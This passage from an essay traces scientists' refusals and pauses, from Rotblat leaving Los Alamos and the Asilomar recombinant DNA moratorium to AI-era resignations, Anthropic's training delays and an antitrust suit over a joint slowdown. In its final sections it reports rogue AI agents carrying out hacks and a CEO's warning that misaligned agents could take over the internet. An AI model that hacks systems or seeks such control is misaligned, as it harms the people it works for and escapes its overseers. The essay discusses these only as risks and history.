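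The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Sotala credits them with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The social conscience of scientists* (Rotblat, 1999) says Pugwash also worked towards the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987. Governments had their own reasons to sign all four, so the conferences' share of the credit is uncertain. But they gave Soviet and American scientists a place to talk about arms control, which is a clearer contribution than any that can be claimed for Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos.

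### Whether there was a race

Rotblat had joined the project because of the race argument, the claim that one should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise build it first. For an individual scientist in the 1940s, it needed five premises:

1. Somebody can build the weapon in time to affect the war.
2. Germany is trying to build it and may well succeed.
3. An Allied bomb would stop Hitler from using his.
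4. The Allies will use theirs only for that purpose.
5. Working on the bomb is the most useful thing this scientist can do.

The first turned out to be true only for the war with Japan, and it was the second that persuaded people. Otto Frisch, who with Rudolf Peierls showed in 1940 that a uranium bomb was practical, explained in his memoirs why he had not dropped the idea and kept quiet: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious." He thought some German had very probably had it too. That was a sensible guess, but as far as anyone can tell, no German had, because the physicists there never grasped that such a bomb needed fast neutrons.

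*Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* describes how the Americans saw themselves as catching up with Germany from 1939 to 1942. After military setbacks in 1942, the Germans gave nuclear research a lower priority. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, writes that they had practically abandoned the bomb by then, which means the race was over about two years before he reached Los Alamos. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. He regretted a factual mistake that he could hardly have discovered in 1939, when he signed the letter to Roosevelt.

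Rotblat came to reject the third premise. He thought that if Hitler had possessed a bomb, his last order would have been to drop it on London, whatever the consequences. In that case, the Allies could have used their own bomb to retaliate, but having it would not have protected London.

The fourth failed early in 1945. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of the American mission investigating the German programme, told an officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it". The scientists had joined to deter Germany, but they had no say in what the weapon was for.

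The fifth is the premise that each scientist was best placed to judge, and Isidor Rabi judged differently from most. He turned down Oppenheimer's offer to become associate director of Los Alamos, partly because he disliked bombing and partly because he thought the Allies could lose the war for lack of radar. Lamperti argues that Rabi was right, since radar was essential to winning the war and the atomic bomb was not. Marnham writes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that a few others, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, refused to work on the bomb at all.

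Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after the German threat had gone. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the majority had no scruples and were content to let others decide. Of these reasons, only the argument about Japan could replace the German threat as a justification for the bomb, and it justified a different use. Secrecy made it harder to reconsider, because the army did not share Goudsmit's findings with Los Alamos, although most people there came to understand there was no German bomb.

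Haydn Belfield's essay "Are you really in a race?" (2022) compares Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that it had only four of them. Belfield warns people working on AI against repeating the mistake. Two false alarms do not show that races are usually imaginary. The Soviet Union did race to build a bomb after 1945, and AI companies are openly competing today. But people working on AI can still misjudge how close a rival is, how much worse that rival would be, and whether their own haste makes the rival go faster. The coefficients k and l in Richardson's equations represent this last effect, which people who feel that they are behind tend to leave out.

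### The objection that someone else will do it

A scientist who resigns from a large project is usually replaced, so the direct effect of leaving is the delay caused by the handover plus any difference in skill between the two people. Rotblat's departure had almost no direct effect. The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb less than seven months after he sailed. Sutton's work at Porton Down suggests the same was true of Richardson's departure.

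Weapons laboratories could not replace their scientists if all scientists refused the work at once. In the 1990s the physicist Hans Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat endorsed the call and also proposed that science graduates take a pledge, like the oath doctors take. But a scientist deciding whether to join such a boycott has to guess how many others will. If too few join, the laboratories fill the vacancies with people who have fewer doubts, and the result may be worse than before.

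Refusal can also work as a public signal, but the authorities suppressed the signal in Rotblat's case. The security officers evidently thought his reason for leaving worth hiding. At Los Alamos he had worked in the group led by Robert Wilson, a physicist from a Quaker background who had misgivings of his own and organised a meeting on "The impact of the gadget on civilization". Wilson stayed. Years later he said that he regretted not having left and knew of nobody who had stopped work. He said the idea "was not in the air", although Rotblat, a member of his own group, had done it. Wilson was the sort of person whom an open resignation might have moved, though perhaps he would have stayed anyway, since Oppenheimer was persuasive.

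Wiener's refusal, by contrast, withheld almost nothing, but his letter reached a national audience. It did little to change military research. A refusal works as a signal only if the people who hear of it are already uneasy and able to act, and Wilson fits that description better than the average reader of the *Atlantic Monthly*.

### Galston and Agent Orange

As a doctoral student in Illinois in the early 1940s, Arthur Galston studied a chemical that made soybeans flower sooner, and he noticed that a heavy dose made the leaves drop off. Army scientists looking for ways to strip foliage later took an interest in the finding. Sotala overstates the connection when he says that the military developed Agent Orange by building on Galston's work. Agent Orange was a mixture of two other compounds, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which other researchers had developed as weedkillers. Galston had no project to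 resign from, but he had helped to show that chemicals could defoliate plants, and he felt responsible.

In 1966 Galston and other plant scientists wrote to President Johnson to object to the herbicide spraying in Vietnam, which had begun in 1962. He continued to campaign with the biologist Matthew Meselson and others. When laboratory tests showed that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in rodents, they took the evidence to the White House. The government suspended the use of Agent Orange in April 1970, too late for the people who had already been sprayed. The campaign took up a good deal of Galston's time, but he kept his professorship at Yale.

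Galston's campaign is the clearest success of the four, though the test results were a large part of the reason. It also had advantages over Szilard's petition, because the spraying was public knowledge and went on for years. That gave people time to collect evidence while there was still spraying to stop.

Galston concluded that nobody can avoid responsibility by choosing harmless projects, because "almost any scientific finding can be perverted", even one about when soybeans flower. He thought a scientist's only recourse is to "remain involved with it to the end", well after publishing the paper. This is a good answer to the replacement objection because a replacement would not stay involved in this way. The army could find another chemist to make a defoliant, but that chemist would not have gone to Washington to argue against it.

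### Expertise without power

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a harsher lesson from the atomic scientists' failure to control the bomb. They argue in a report that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and that the only reliable way to affect decisions is to be the person who makes them. Niels Bohr had all four advantages, and in 1944 he met both Churchill and Roosevelt to urge them to tell the Soviets about the bomb before an arms race began. Roosevelt said he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

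*Palladium*'s "Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class" (2021) makes the same case by comparing Szilard with Vannevar Bush. Szilard met James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, at Byrnes's home and proposed that scientists advise the Cabinet directly on nuclear weapons. Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" put Byrnes off. Bush had moved to Washington before the war, learned how it worked, and won support in the military and Congress. He then got Roosevelt's approval for a new research agency in under ten minutes.

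The comparison supports the argument less than it seems to, because Bush won control over how scientists developed weapons and generally left their use to generals and politicians. Nobody knows whether he would have kept his position if he had asked for what Szilard wanted. Scientists without office also won sometimes. After the war Szilard and others campaigned against military control of atomic energy, and Congress put it under a civilian commission. Galston also succeeded without holding office. Outsiders seem to do best when officials are still undecided or can give way without losing much, and neither condition held for the bomb in 1945.

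### Refusals in AI

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Hinton was 75 and had already done the work, so Google lost little when he left, but he gained an audience, as Wiener had.

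Younger researchers have more to lose. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, a milder version of the silence imposed on Rotblat. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said publicly that no laboratory knew how to align AI systems with human intentions, and that competition pushed even responsible companies to speed up. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, saying that surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human approval had deserved more deliberation. Neither departure stopped the work, but both gave reasons that colleagues could consider, which Rotblat could not do.

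An AI company is harder to replace than an employee because few companies can build the most capable models. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set the terms on which OpenAI replaced it, but otherwise the Pentagon only switched suppliers.

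The courts have split over the punishment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Burja and Lerangis argue that scientists should acquire that kind of control, but the government treated it as a reason to exclude the company.

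## Pausing research together: the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, and every laboratory observed it. Szilard's friends had failed to get every laboratory to accept a restriction on research in 1939. The moratorium ended at a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people have since asked of new technologies, from gene editing to AI, whether each is "another Asilomar moment".

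Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign genes each time it divides and may also make the proteins those genes encode.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's lab at Stanford, took a summer course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, so he phoned Berg and urged him to stop. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack later compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb.

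Berg was annoyed and at first saw no real danger. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that he discussed the hazards that summer with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily. By the winter, after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he had decided not to put the hybrid DNA into living cells. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz, who had reached her own decision, told Berg that she would not go on with the project, partly because she doubted that scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all.

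They missed out on a discovery because of their restraint. In 1972 Mertz helped to find a much easier way to join DNA, used it to make new SV40 hybrids, and then destroyed them in a steriliser. The next year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used the method to put recombined antibiotic-resistance genes into bacteria. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them to do the same with frog DNA. Berg heard about Morrow's experiment only afterwards and was upset. Cohen and Boyer got the patents. Nobody had done the experiment that Pollack feared, but one laboratory's pause had not slowed the rest of the field.

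Boyer described the new work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting. The audience voted overwhelmingly to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish the request. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter, warning that "certain hybrid molecules may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The virologist David Baltimore (2022) recalls that the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg phoned a few colleagues, including Baltimore, and formed a committee himself.

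In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. It asked only for caution with a third kind, which covered work like Morrow's. The committee kept the list short partly so other scientists would accept it. Many disliked the request anyway, and James Watson, who had signed it, soon changed his mind.

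About 150 scientists and physicians met in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists, and until the end, the organisers did not expect them to agree. On the last night Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained what could happen to scientists and their institutions if an escaped organism hurt someone. His talk frightened people. The next day they voted overwhelmingly to resume research, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be riskier, although Watson, Cohen and Lederberg voted against. The precautions included safer laboratories and strains of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits.

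The NIH, which paid for most of the research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines and made following them a condition of its funding. It relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they imposed few constraints.

### Grace's assessment

MIRI commissioned a study of the conference to find out whether this success story is true and what it implies for AI. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines how closely the episode resembles efforts to make AI safe, how well it worked, and what else people can learn from it.

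Grace compared recombinant DNA with AI safety on six features that make AI safety work look unpromising. The danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, and predicting it takes complicated reasoning. The precautions are useless if the danger isn't real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and the work has to start at least fifteen years ahead. Grace found that recombinant DNA was broadly similar on four of these. One exception was that eminent biologists led the effort, and three of the five organisers later won Nobel Prizes. The other was that the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do.

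Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and the people who run the leading companies now warn about AI, and few of them still think the danger is distant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

Grace's verdict on the conference's success is mixed. The organisers achieved their immediate aims, since scientists observed the moratorium and followed the guidelines. But the hazards turned out to be close to non-existent, so the precautions probably prevented no disaster. This doesn't make them a mistake, because someone can think an experiment is probably safe and still want protection against a small chance of catastrophe. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known in 1975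 that the hazards were so small.

The conference made people take laboratory safety more seriously, a side effect that was its clearest benefit. Molecular biology had attracted newcomers who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. After an earlier meeting on tumour viruses in 1973, Berg had his own staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had got into their bodies. Nobody reported an illness, but a laboratory that couldn't contain this virus was poorly prepared to work with anything more dangerous.

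It is unclear whether the same process would have stopped truly dangerous research. The organisers kept some experiments off limits, and the moratorium shows that biologists were willing to give up work they wanted to do. But they gave up only two kinds of experiment for about seven months, and closing a whole field permanently would have been a far greater sacrifice. Many of them wanted to get back to work, and some thought nobody should ever constrain science. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed.

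Grace uses an example to show that the value of precautions depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month, and that precautions reduce the chance of an escape causing an outbreak from 100% to 50%. If the disease is a brief stomach ache, there will be six outbreaks a year instead of twelve, so the precautions have solved half the problem. But if the disease ends civilisation, only the first outbreak matters, and the precautions delay it by a month on average.

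More generally, if the chance of an outbreak in any month is *p*, the average wait for the first one is 1/*p* months. Halving *p* doubles the wait, which adds much more time when the wait is already long. A 90 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without an outbreak requires *p* to be about 1 in 5,700. A laboratory that started with monthly outbreaks would therefore need to cut the risk several thousandfold. Precautions that are adequate for ordinary accidents can be almost useless against a disaster that nobody survives.

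### Scientists as their own regulators

Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. If this were only because people know more about their own work, a few days of discussion among experts should have removed most of the disagreement. Pollack, who raised the first alarm, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if the experiment had been his own. This is a good reason to have someone else judge the risk, though that person can be another scientist, since Berg listened to Pollack, who was a biologist.

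Another complaint is that the conference's scope was too narrow. Baltimore announced at the opening session that it would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), objected that this put the focus "on the means, not the ends". Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the narrow scope was essential to the meeting's success. Berg said that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that arguments about values would have crowded out the technical questions. Scientists later tried a similar process for stem-cell research and failed, because the dispute there is moral.

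This is a good defence of the agenda, though it leaves the larger questions for others to answer. States had already addressed weapons by treaty. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the conference. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A session at Asilomar would hardly have prevented that when a treaty could not.

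The most serious charge is that scientists regulated themselves to stop anyone else from regulating them, and many who attended admitted to this motive. The organisers wouldn't publish one working group's dissent at length beside the recommendations, and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suspects they feared outsiders would take control if they saw scientists disagree. Cohen complained that people who disagreed with the organisers were afraid to speak. In Berg's view, scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch. Their guidelines were also easy to relax once the danger faded, which is harder to do with a law.

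But the outside control that the scientists feared did little damage where it happened. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the research and had a board of mostly non-scientists review it. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules helped the industry to operate there. The scientists were probably wrong to assume that only they could write workable rules.

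For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar, many of them too young to remember the first conference. This time the agenda included biological weapons and AI, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. The participants produced 27 "entreaties" on governing biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public, but this is a much weaker result than a set of rules backed by a funder. One person interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) found it hard to imagine another meeting like the original, because the tools are now cheap and widely available.

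### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the small size of the field made agreement easier in the 1970s. AI has far more researchers, but only a few companies can train the most capable models, so pausing work on those models would require fewer parties to agree than the moratorium did. Some of those companies are in China, however. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, which limits how long American companies could pause alone without losing their lead.

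A bigger difference is who funds the research. Almost every academic biologist in the United States had to follow the guidelines to keep NIH money. The leading AI companies are financed by private investors who want growth, and no public agency provides enough of their funding to set conditions. Still, scientists observed the moratorium for seven months before any funder enforced restrictions.

There was some commercial pressure in 1975, though it was weaker. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that the race to clone the insulin gene that followed led to a breach of the guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Grace, however, companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most academics, because they had more money for safety and good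 reason to avoid trouble. So commercial pressure may make it harder to agree on a pause without making safety rules harder to follow.

The AI companies that would have to pause are already selling their products. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called on laboratories to slow down or pause in June 2026, days after reportedly filing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Critics raised the same objection to Asilomar, where much less money was at stake.

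Fear of legislation also pushed the biologists to agree. AI companies face a similar threat from Congress, but some of their leaders are asking for regulation, whereas the biologists wanted to avoid it. Fear of liability has changed the most, because companies now have to worry about being sued over the agreement itself.

### From principles to a delay

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, one of which is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. No one suspended any research. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* considers defining an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until a meeting can sort out the issues, a definition the 2017 meeting does not fit.

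The institute asked for an actual pause in March 2023. Its open letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to reveal much about how to align stronger ones, and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The letter proposed using it to write shared safety rules, much as the biologists did. But the institute was asking companies to stop improving their main product, whereas Berg's committee had asked colleagues to postpone a few specific experiments.

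By 2026 companies had begun to pause on their own. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had halted some training after rogue AI agents carried out hacks. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones.

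Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two figures are compatible because researchers keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so the company can make up most of the lost time later.

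The 14-day wait would do more because it would apply to every new model. Lifland's group expects that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

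A pause can also be judged by what people do during it. The moratorium was useful because biologists spent the time preparing rules, and Anthropic may get better security out of its six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But nobody else has to observe Anthropic's delay, so it is not a moratorium. It is closer to Berg's decision in 1971, which let others get ahead but was well known among biologists and helped start the discussion that led to Asilomar. Amodei hopes for something similar, a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practices.

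Lifland doubts that this will be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This race argument is stronger than it was for Rotblat because the rival demonstrably exists. Lifland accepts part of it, since he would resume development if China refused a deal and raced ahead.

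### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown by American companies would achieve more than a delay by one of them, but it may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Amodei published his first essay on 12 September and that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, leaders of the other three companies, publicly agreed with it the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

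The subscribers object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They would allow Berg's individual decision of 1971 but forbid the moratorium of 1974, although only the moratorium kept everyone from doing the experiments. The biologists never faced this problem, because they worked mostly in universities and were not selling anything to the public.

Four executives praising an idea in public is weak evidence of a conspiracy. An actual agreement would be harder to defend, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that defendants cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

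Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies could begin work on safety without one. That is true of testing and sharing safety methods, but much less clearly true of agreeing to limit the speed of development. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. His concern is reasonable, since companies that agree to release new models more slowly also avoid the expense of competing.

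The subscribers accept that companies may ask Congress for an exemption or for regulation. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would include limits on the pace of development. If Congress passed it, the companies could all slow down without having to agree with one another.
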